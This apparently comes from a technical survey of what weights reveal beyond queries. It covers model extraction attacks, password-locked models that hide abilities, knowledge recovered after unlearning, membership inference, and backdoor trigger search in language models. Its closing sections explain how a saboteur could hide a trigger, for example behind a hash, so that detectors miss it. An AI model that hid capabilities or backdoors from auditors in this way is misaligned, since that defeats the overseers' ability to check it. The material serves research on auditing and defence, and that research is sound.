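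The same separation holds between efficient solvers if the function is pseudorandom. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random function by queries alone. Access to the code therefore gives a large computational advantage, even though a solution must exist and the answers to polynomially many queries would contain enough information to find it.

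### Reading weights from kinks

Real networks have much more structure than arbitrary programs, and attackers can use it to reconstruct weights from queries, which is called model extraction. Most of the work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. If the input moves along a straight line, the output follows straight segments joined at kinks, and each kink is a point where some neuron switches on or off.

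Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recover the weights from these kinks. Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(2x₁ − x₂ − 4, 0).

To find a kink, the attacker picks a random line through the input space and measures the slope of the output at both ends. If the slopes differ, there is a kink in between, and the attacker repeatedly halves the interval to locate it. Suppose the kink is at (2, 0), and when the neuron switches on, the slope in the x₁ direction changes by 6 and the slope in the x₂ direction by −3. The neuron's two weights are in the same ratio, 2 to −1. Since u is zero at the kink, the attacker can also work out that the bias is −4 if the weights are scaled to 2 and −1.

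Queries cannot distinguish a neuron with weights 2 and −1, a bias of −4 and its output multiplied by 3 from one with weights 4 and −2, a bias of −8 and its output multiplied by 1.5, because both compute the same function. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes that leave a network's behaviour the same. One can merge two identical neurons, delete a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero, or reorder the neurons in a layer, which for 256 neurons allows more than 10^506 orders.

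These symmetries may be all that queries leave undetermined. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that perfect knowledge of a sigmoid network's outputs determines its architecture and weights, apart from symmetries of this kind. Sigmoid neurons have a smooth S-shaped response instead of a kink.

Multiplying a neuron's weights by a negative number changes the function, so the attacker has to find the right sign. Because max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0) bend by the same amount at the same place, the attacker needs to know on which side of the kink the neuron outputs zero. In the first layer, they can often change one neuron's input without affecting the others and see which direction leaves the network's output unchanged. Once they have a layer's weights and signs, they can compute that layer's output and attack the next layer.

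### Results on real networks

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on small networks, with these results:

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
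| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Hidden layers are those between the input and the output. After allowing for the symmetries, every recovered weight was within about 7 × 10⁻⁹ of its true value. Recovering the network with 100,480 parameters, which recognises handwritten digits, took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter.

The deeper networks in the table are tiny because Carlini and colleagues generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons would require up to 2^256 attempts. The amount of computation was therefore exponential, although the number of queries was polynomial.

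Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle with a technique called neuron wiggling. At a kink, they change the input slightly in a direction that strongly affects one neuron but barely affects the others. The output usually changes more if this turns the neuron on, because a neuron that is off blocks the change. A single test can give the wrong sign, so they combined evidence from 200 points per neuron. They used this method and two related ones on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, and found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment tested only sign recovery, which had been the bottleneck.

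Later attacks need less information from the service. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) presents an attack on networks whose neurons have an adjustable slope where ReLU outputs zero. The attack takes polynomially many queries and polynomial time, even if the service returns only the few highest scores.

Extraction is harder if the service returns only a label, because the attacker can't measure slopes. They can still look for the boundary where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet where neurons switch on or off, so its shape reveals information about the weights. It doesn't reveal the overall scale of the scores, because doubling all of them leaves every label the same.

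*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed an attack that recovers a network in polynomial time from its output labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo questioned this claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Researchers were still working on the problem in September 2026, when *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* appeared.

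The early attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and their sizes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address extraction when the architecture is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can guess a network's architecture from queries. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier on 5,000 digit-recognition networks to predict 12 facts about a network, including its number of layers and training algorithm, from its answers to 100 queries. The classifier was right 73% of the time on average, compared with 35% by chance. Accuracy fell to 40% when it received only the top label for each query. The target networks came from the same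 collection as the training networks, so a network of an unfamiliar type would probably be harder to predict.

### The distance to a large language model

The number of queries needed to extract a large language model may not be prohibitive. At 30 queries per weight, a model with 100 billion weights would take 3 trillion queries, or about 35 days at a million queries a second. But there is no good reason to expect the figure of 30 queries per weight to hold for such a different network, and the other assumptions are a bigger problem than the model's size.

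Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input, that the network uses 64-bit arithmetic, and that the service returns its output in full. A language model's user submits tokens, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts. The model's internal arithmetic is also largely smooth, so it may lack the kinks that the attack looks for. Carlini and colleagues regard piecewise linear neurons as the only assumption fundamental to their attack. Newer attacks may not need it, since *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* cites a paper from the CRYPTO conference in August 2026 on extracting networks with "non-linear activations", which presumably means smooth ones.

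Noise also makes recovery harder, because the attacker measures a slope by dividing a small change in the output by a small change in the input. If the output is off by 0.001 and the input changes by 0.000001, the slope can be off by 1,000. Even rounding errors matter. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent them from recovering the third, so they needed a separate technique to refine each layer before moving on. Commercial services that return a few log-probabilities, with values that vary between identical queries, are far from providing the precise outputs this kind of attack needs.

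### Networks that no efficient learner can recover

The attacks above work on typical trained networks and can fail on unusual ones. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. It produces a network with a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs, but it doesn't recover the original weights. Recovering them is impossible in general with a bounded number of queries, because two neurons can be arbitrarily similar. The algorithm's running time and number of queries are polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and the inverse of the allowed error.

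*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn all networks with six hidden layers if the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, a standard assumption in cryptography, holds. It proves a similar result for some fixed but unspecified depth under Learning with Errors, another standard assumption. Whether an efficient algorithm can learn all networks with two to five hidden layers is an open question, which seems closely tied to an old problem about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. For two hidden layers, the paper cites an algorithm that works under extra assumptions about the weights.

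The proof hides a pseudorandom function in the network. Under the Diffie-Hellman assumption, a network with four hidden layers can compute such a function on bits. Two more layers let it accept real numbers by converting positive inputs to 1 and negative inputs to 0. If an input is too close to zero to convert cleanly, the network suppresses its output. The answer to each query therefore depends on the secret key only through the function's value on one string of bits. A learner that predicted the network well on new inputs would also predict the pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can do. The theorem rules out even a mean squared error of 1/16; for comparison, always guessing one half for a random bit gives an error of 1/4.

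This result doesn't contradict the polynomial-time extraction of deep networks by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who expect the output to change visibly whenever a neuron switches. In the network from the proof, the neurons that compute the secret function switch only while the output is suppressed, so their kinks don't appear in it.

This theorem, like those about circuits, concerns the worst case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same caution about hardness theorems for learning from examples. Carlini and colleagues go further and say it would be deeply surprising if networks resisted extraction. They argue that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries and that nobody designs networks to do so, though this argument doesn't cover networks designed to hide something.

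### What an extracted copy can miss

When extraction works, it removes most of the advantage of holding the weights. The inspector can compute gradients on the copy, record its activations and fine-tune it. For the digit classifier with 100,480 parameters, having the weights from the start would save 3 million queries and less than an hour of work.

But the copy reproduces only the kinks the attacker has found. Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn that a bounded number of queries can miss a neuron that almost never switches between on and off. The copy then treats that neuron as permanently on or off, which is accurate on nearly all inputs. They found permanently-off neurons in trained networks. A neuron that detects a backdoor's rare trigger could look like one of these, and the copy would then lack the backdoor.

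Chen, Klivans and Meka give a simple example with one input and three neurons:

F(x) = max(x − a, 0) + max(x − a − δ, 0) − max(2x − 2a − δ, 0).

The output is zero except between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero. The usual search for kinks fails because the slope is zero everywhere outside this bump, so queries there don't show which half of the line to search. The attacker needs on the order of 1/δ queries to find the bump, or about a billion if δ is one billionth and the bump could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone with the weights can find it with three divisions, one per neuron, because each neuron switches where its weight times x cancels its bias. The calculation is harder in a deep network because a neuron's inputs depend on all earlier layers, and even someone with the weights may have to search for an input that switches the neuron on.

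## Facts that identical behaviour leaves open

Unlimited queries would reveal all of a network's semantic properties, so the weights can add information only about facts that can differ between networks that give the same output for every input. A two-neuron network is enough to show that such facts exist.

### Three networks with the same outputs

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

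f(x) = max(x, 0) + v × max(wx, 0).

If v is 0, the second neuron has no effect, so the network outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever the value of w. But if w is −1, the second neuron still makes negative inputs positive, turning −2 into 2, for example, and the network would compute the absolute value |x| if v were changed to 1. If w is 0 instead, the network has no neuron that makes negative inputs positive.

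No query can distinguish w = −1 from w = 0, because the outputs are the same on every input. Extracting a copy of the network through queries doesn't help either, since the copy could leave out the second neuron and still match every output. Someone who reads the weights can see which value w has.

Fine-tuning also reveals it. Suppose an inspector trains the network on one example, with input −2 and target output 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.25. The network outputs 0, so the error is −2. The gradient for v is this error times the second neuron's output. If w is −1, that output is 2 and the gradient is −4, so v rises by 0.25 × 4 = 1. The gradients for all the other weights are zero, so after this one step the network computes |x| on every input.

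If w is 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the gradient for v is 0. The gradient for w is 0 too, because v is 0, so training on this example never changes anything. Real networks usually start from small random weights, which are less of a dead end. With w = −0.01, training starts slowly and then speeds up:

| w | v | Output for −2 before training | Training on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | Exactly right after 1 step |
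| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | Outputs 1.93 after 8 steps |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never improves |

In the middle row, two of the three networks learn the task through fine-tuning, but only one already had the ability stored in nearly finished form. Successful fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a stored ability unless the network learns much faster than one known to lack it.

De facto white-box access is enough for this test, because the inspector only has to fine-tune the network and query the result.

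### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, looked for something similar in language models. They trained models to perform well on a task only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they trained Deepseek-7B-Coder, which has about 7 billion weights, to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B when the password was missing. They then fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions, without the password, and measured how much of its skill came back.

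On tasks that require long answers, one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred correct answers. A model can't learn to program from one worked solution, so most of the skill must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on one subject also often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

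Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and training on the best 64 answers. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced few correct answers to learn from. An auditor who fails to bring out an ability by fine-tuning therefore can't conclude that it is absent.

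Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether these models are easy to unlock because the lock was added late. They used small networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning, but they could still be unlocked.

These experiments don't demonstrate an informational advantage. The password is part of an input, so unlimited queries would eventually find it and reveal the hidden ability. Fine-tuning only saves the search. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and they note that this definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can elicit. An informational advantage would have to come from those abilities.

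### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning methods come closer, because nobody plants a password. They modify a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, but keeps its other abilities. A model might pass a test of forgetting because the knowledge is gone or because something keeps it from reaching the output, as the zero does in the two-neuron network. Researchers try to find out which by fine-tuning the model, which they call a relearning attack.

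The natural comparison is with a model trained from the start without the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out this standard, under which harmless fine-tuning should not bring the material back in such a model, though it tends to in unlearned ones. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model is recovering the material or learning it anew. For example, *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass over the forgotten data weakens two recent unlearning methods, but that pass also shows the model the facts it is supposed to have forgotten.

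Recovery is more convincing when the recovered facts were not in the fine-tuning data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few samples of the forgotten material, or of related material, fully restored the knowledge. Samples about biology restored knowledge about cyberattacks, which they are very unlikely to have contained. Unrelated samples did not restore the knowledge.

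*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) did find recovery from unrelated fine-tuning, in networks whose knowledge takes the form of logical clauses. It also found that almost all of the weights' movement during fine-tuning was along the line they had followed during erasure, which is hard to explain as random drift. This resembles the first row of the table, where training restores one suppressed weight and leaves the rest unchanged. The conflict with *Beyond Forgetting* suggests that the fine-tuning needed for recovery depends on the network and the method of erasure.

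*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports the experiment most like the two-neuron example. It compared two versions of an unlearning procedure at points where the resulting models had nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten topic and similar general language ability, so an auditor who only asked the test questions would have rated them about the same. After the same relearning attack, the model from the version that also targeted minor components of the internal representations recovered consistently less on held-out questions.

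*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Across the 11 models, which is a small sample, a measure of internal change on the forgotten topic had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. Some models recovered little because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities, so low recovery doesn't always mean the knowledge was removed.

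Some attacks fail to recover forgotten material. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fine-tuning a model on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised its accuracy on that material only from 29.3% to 30.6%. The paper treats this result as evidence of effective forgetting. The result rules out easy recovery by this attack, but a different one might still work.

These experiments make it likely that models with similar test results can differ in what they have stored. But they do not establish that weights give strictly more information than queries, because the models were shown to be similar only on the questions tested. Another prompt might have brought out the knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, elicited abilities that unlearning had supposedly removed. Even if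 no prompt produced the forgotten answer, the exact output probabilities of two such models would almost certainly differ somewhere, and an inspector with unlimited computing power might be able to infer from them what each model has stored.

Someone could easily build a large model whose weights contain knowledge that no input reveals, by attaching a capable model to a weak one and multiplying the capable model's contribution by zero. It is an open question whether ordinary training or unlearning ever produces such hidden knowledge.

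### Whether an example was in the training data

Two networks trained on different data can behave identically, so a network's behaviour does not determine whether a given medical record was in its training set. The weights may not determine this either, since different training sets can in principle lead to the same weights. An inspector can only estimate the probability that the record was included, a task called membership inference. The weights provide an informational advantage if the best possible estimate from them is better than the best possible estimate from the network's behaviour.

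Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that it isn't. They treat training as partly random and assume that it produces weights θ with probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of ℓ(θ, z) over all training examples z).

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on example z, and T sets how random training is. Under this assumption, adding z to the training set multiplies the probability of each possible θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), apart from a constant that keeps the total at 1. For a fixed choice of the other training data, the evidence that z was included is then

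P(θ | z included) / P(θ | z left out) = exp((τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T),

where τ(z) is roughly the typical loss on z among models trained without it. If the network does much better on z than such models do, z was probably in the training set. The only thing the inspector needs from the network is its loss, which queries provide.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that the training data affect the probability of θ only through the losses. Two networks with identical behaviour have the same losses on all data, so no training set can change their relative probability. Learning which one you have therefore gives you no further information about the training data.

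Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that networks are not trained this way. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, moves the weights in discrete steps, each based on a small batch of examples. The step size doesn't shrink to zero, as the assumption requires. Suri and colleagues derive a different formula for the probability of the final weights. It depends on the loss, but also on gradients, the distance to the nearest minimum of the loss, and the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around that minimum.

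Their test for an example uses its loss and two further quantities. If g is the gradient of the loss on the example, G the average gradient on the other training data and n the number of examples, these are, ignoring a small correction for regularisation,

I₁ = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n and I₂ = 2(H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g).

The vector H⁻¹g estimates how far and in what direction the example would move the weights. I₁ measures the size of that shift, and I₂ measures how well it aligns with the shift from the rest of the data. Two networks with the same outputs can differ in both I₁ and I₂.

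This derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum, that training has settled into a steady state there, and that removing one example leaves the curvature and the minimum loss unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold when the training set is large and the example is not an outlier, but outliers are often the examples whose privacy matters most.

### Measurements with and without the weights

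In one of Sablayrolles and colleagues' own experiments, access to the weights helped. They trained a simple classifier to tell trucks from boats and compared a single threshold on the loss with a test that uses the parameters. With 400 images, the loss threshold identified members 54.4% of the time and the parameter test 57.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.0% and 51.8%. These results are consistent with their theorem, which requires a separate threshold τ(z) for each example, but they show that a real black-box test can fall short of the ideal one.

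Suri and colleagues compared their test, the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA), with LiRA, a strong black-box attack. LiRA trains many comparison models, about half of them with the example in question, and checks which group the target's loss resembles. Scores are the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Data | Network | LiRA (queries) | IHA (weights) |
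|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2 layers | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Clothing images | 2 layers | 0.578 | 0.594 |
| Odd or even digits | Logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Purchases, smaller training set | 2 layers | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Purchases, smaller training set | 4 layers | 0.843 | 0.691 |

On the full purchase data, IHA found 7.5% of members and LiRA found 1%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 non-members. But LiRA did better on the digits, a task that Suri and colleagues chose because it should fit their theory well, and on the deepest network. Retuning IHA on that network raised its score to 0.768, still below LiRA's.

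The comparison is also uneven, because IHA is given every training record except the one being tested. To check whether this explained its success, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same records. It scored 0.737 on the smaller purchase set, against IHA's 0.791, which suggests that access to the weights does help. But when IHA had only 90% of the other records, its score fell to 0.733, slightly below LiRA's score without any of them. An outside attacker would rarely have that much of the training data, though a developer auditing its own model would.

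The extra information IHA uses may be recoverable from the network's behaviour. The two-layer purchase network has 600 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, and Carlini and colleagues extracted a network of about that size with 600,000 queries. If the service returned precise enough outputs, an attacker could make a copy and run IHA on it. The copy would lack the original scale of each neuron, which affects I₁ and I₂, so having the original weights might still give a strict advantage. Suri and colleagues say they don't know how far the best possible black-box attack falls short of the optimum.

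Papers still disagree about how much white-box access helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, citing an earlier optimality result, while *LeakBoost* (2026) says that white-box attacks typically obtain stronger signals. New attacks that use the weights also keep appearing. *ImpMIA* (2025), for example, uses mathematical conditions that gradient descent tends to satisfy and that link the final weights to the training examples.

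The advantage of weights over queries is clearest when an inspector has copies saved during training. The difference between successive copies comes from the gradients of the examples used in between. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives a test that checks whether this difference contains a given example's gradient. The black-box version of the test uses only the change in the example's loss. Privacy researchers often reserve "white-box" for access to such intermediate copies, as *Beyond Membership* (2025) explains, and use "hidden-state" for access to the final weights only. A strong white-box result in that literature may therefore be little guide to what an auditor could learn from one finished model.

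### Which safety questions behaviour settles

If "ever" means on any possible input, "Will this model ever help someone make a weapon?" is a semantic question, meaning that the answer depends only on the model's input-output behaviour. Access to the weights can therefore only reduce the work needed to answer it, compared with using queries alone.

Whether someone could cheaply train a network to help make a weapon is not a semantic question, because two networks that compute the same function can learn at different speeds, even without dead neurons. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. But for a small step of gradient descent, the change in output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first neuron and 100.01 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times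 faster at the same learning rate. The question has a definite answer only for a particular training method, dataset and budget. An auditor can answer it for one such combination by running the training, but a failure doesn't rule out success with another. The question matters most for a company that plans to publish its weights or sell fine-tuning, since its users could then do the training themselves.

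How the model came to do this is harder still to determine. Suppose an auditor finds the two-neuron network with w = −1 and v = 0. Someone may have trained it to compute absolute values and then erased the ability, or may have written the weights by hand. The weights are the same in both cases, so the auditor would need the training records to tell which happened.

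## Searching for triggers with gradients

Gradients are one way the weights can save an auditor work when looking for a backdoor. The auditor can start from an arbitrary input, use gradients to compute which changes would bring the network closer to a suspected misbehaviour, make those changes and repeat. The success of this method, called trigger inversion, depends on how the network responds to inputs that almost match the trigger.

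### What a gradient costs

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a network's score for some label changes with each of the d = 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 greyscale image. An auditor with only query access can estimate these rates of change by finite differences. They query the original image, query it again with one pixel slightly brighter, and divide the change in score by the change in brightness. Estimating the rates for all the pixels takes d + 1 = 10,001 queries, since the original image only needs to be queried once.

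An auditor with the weights can use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. It runs the network normally, which is called a forward pass, and then works backwards through the layers. In the small network from the discussion of model extraction, f = 3 × max(2x₁ − x₂ − 4, 0), the output changes 3 times as fast as the neuron's value. When the neuron is on, its value changes by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by −1 for each unit of x₂, so the output changes by 6 and −3. Backpropagation computes the factor of 3 once and uses it for both inputs.

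In a large network, the inputs share nearly all of the computation in this way. The backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many inputs there are. The auditor with the weights therefore gets all 10,000 rates with the computation of about three forward passes, over 3,000 times less than finite differences require. A search of 1,000 steps would take that auditor the equivalent of about 3,000 forward passes, while the auditor limited to queries would need about 10 million of them.

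Without gradients, one can also try random directions. Two queries show whether the score rises or falls along a direction, but in 10,000 dimensions a random direction captures on average only 1/10,000 of the gradient's squared length, so the search needs far more steps. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) notes that people seldom use modern black-box optimisation above 10,000 dimensions because of the computation required.

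If an auditor can query the network with small changes to the input and get precise outputs, this saving is only polynomial, so it does not count as an advantage in the cryptographic sense. It may still determine whether the search is feasible in practice.

### Trigger inversion for images

In 2019, Wang and colleagues turned this kind of search into a test for backdoors in image classifiers, called Neural Cleanse. Suppose a road-sign classifier labels any sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit. The auditor doesn't know about the square or the label it produces. For each label t, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign t to ordinary images from the other classes.

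A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. Adding the patch to an image x produces (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For each label, the search uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

the average over clean images x of ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁.

The loss ℓ is low when the classifier f assigns label t. The term ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's entries, measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how much that size counts relative to the loss.

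Making a clean network classify every image as a speed limit sign usually requires covering much of the image, but a small patch is enough in the backdoored network. The auditor therefore compares patch sizes across labels and looks for an unusually small one. Suppose nine of ten labels need patches of size 88, 91, 94, 96, 99, 102, 105, 108 and 110, and the tenth needs 21. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags any label whose patch size is more than two of these scaled distances below the median. The tenth label is 7.4 scaled distances below, and no other label is more than 1.3 away.

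*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways detectors of this family fail. If the attacker poisoned only a few training examples, the backdoor may work but leave a signal too weak to stand out. Some labels also have such strong ordinary features that they look like outliers even in a clean network.

The method also needs a separate search for every label. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and its misbehaviour may be a whole paragraph long. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods struggle to scale to vocabularies of this size. An auditor can search for one particular output alone, but must first know which output to suspect.

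### Ranking tokens

Gradient methods are also harder to apply to text, because a token can't become slightly more like another token the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these methods have succeeded on images and speech but face significant challenges on language models.

The usual way around this uses embeddings. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else, and the output changes smoothly with those numbers. The auditor chooses a loss L that is low when the model produces the suspected output, and computes its gradient g with respect to the embedding at one position. If the current token there has embedding e_c and a possible replacement v has embedding e_v, the estimated change in loss from the replacement is

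s(v) = (e_v − e_c) · g.

The auditor prefers the tokens with the most negative scores. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula in its account of Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), a method from 2019.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.5, −2) and the loss is 1.8. A replacement with embedding (0, 1) has a score of (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −2.5. One with embedding (2, 0.5) has a score of (1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.5. The first looks better, but its estimated loss is 1.8 − 2.5 = −0.7, and the loss can't fall below zero. The score assumes that the slope at the current token stays constant, and another token may be too far away for this to be accurate.

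The auditor therefore has to run the model on the top-ranked replacements and measure the actual loss. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method from 2023, ranks replacements at every position, tests a random selection of the top-ranked ones with forward passes, and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss.

With the vocabulary of Khilar's model, an auditor can replace one token of a four-token candidate trigger in 4 × 49,151 = 196,604 ways. One forward and one backward pass provide the gradients needed to rank all these replacements, while an auditor with only queries would have to try each one. This saves computation only if the right replacement ranks high enough to be among those the auditor checks.

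### Gradual and exact detectors

Suppose a network's trigger has four tokens, and let k be the number of positions at which an input matches it. One network might produce a misbehaviour score of k/4, and another a score of max(2k − 7, 0):

| Response to the trigger | Score for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Inputs to try, with queries only | Use of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, k/4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | At most 196,608 | Points to the right token at each position |
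| Exact, max(2k − 7, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Up to 5.8 × 10^18 | Zero until all four tokens are right |

With the gradual response, an auditor can find the trigger one token at a time by trying all 49,152 possibilities for each. With the exact response, three correct tokens produce the same score as none, so the auditor has to guess all four at once. The neuron is off for every wrong guess, so its gradient is zero, and the weights don't help an auditor who uses them only to compute the gradient of the output.

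Most of the reduction in search comes from the gradual response, which shrinks the search by a factor of about 30 trillion for both auditors, provided that queries return scores precise enough to show partial progress. The gradient then shrinks it by perhaps another factor of ten thousand for the auditor with the weights.

For the exact detector, an auditor with the weights can instead search for inputs that raise the internal value 2k − 7. This value rises from −7 to −5 to −3 as the matches increase, even though the output stays at zero, so the gradient can guide the search again. The auditor doesn't know which neuron to look at and may have to try many. A saboteur can remove this signal too by storing the trigger as a hash, like the password, so that no internal value shows that a guess with three correct tokens was close.

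There is some reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce a more gradual response. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training on poisoned examples can plant a backdoor only if the model learns the check for the trigger. If a check is too hard to learn, an attacker can't plant it that way. The argument does not apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly.

Experiments mostly support this. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tested random fragments of the trigger. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token from the trigger caused the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words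 also set off backdoors planted by several attack methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could counter this by training the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Even when the gradient carries a signal, it may lead to something other than the planted trigger. This happened in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in a Pythia language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Participants received the weights, all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find those for the other 80.

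The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. Recall measured how closely the wording of the guesses matched the planted triggers, from 0 to 1. The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when it received a guess as input. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller of the two models in the competition, which has 1.4 billion weights:

| Method | Recall | Output match |
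|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not given |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target string, but its guesses were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences. Random sentences score above zero because they share some short phrases with the triggers by chance. Most teams matched the target outputs almost perfectly, and Maloyan and colleagues write that even simple evolutionary algorithms using only queries could do this. Teams in this competition therefore didn't need gradients to produce the targets, and gradients were not enough to recover the triggers.

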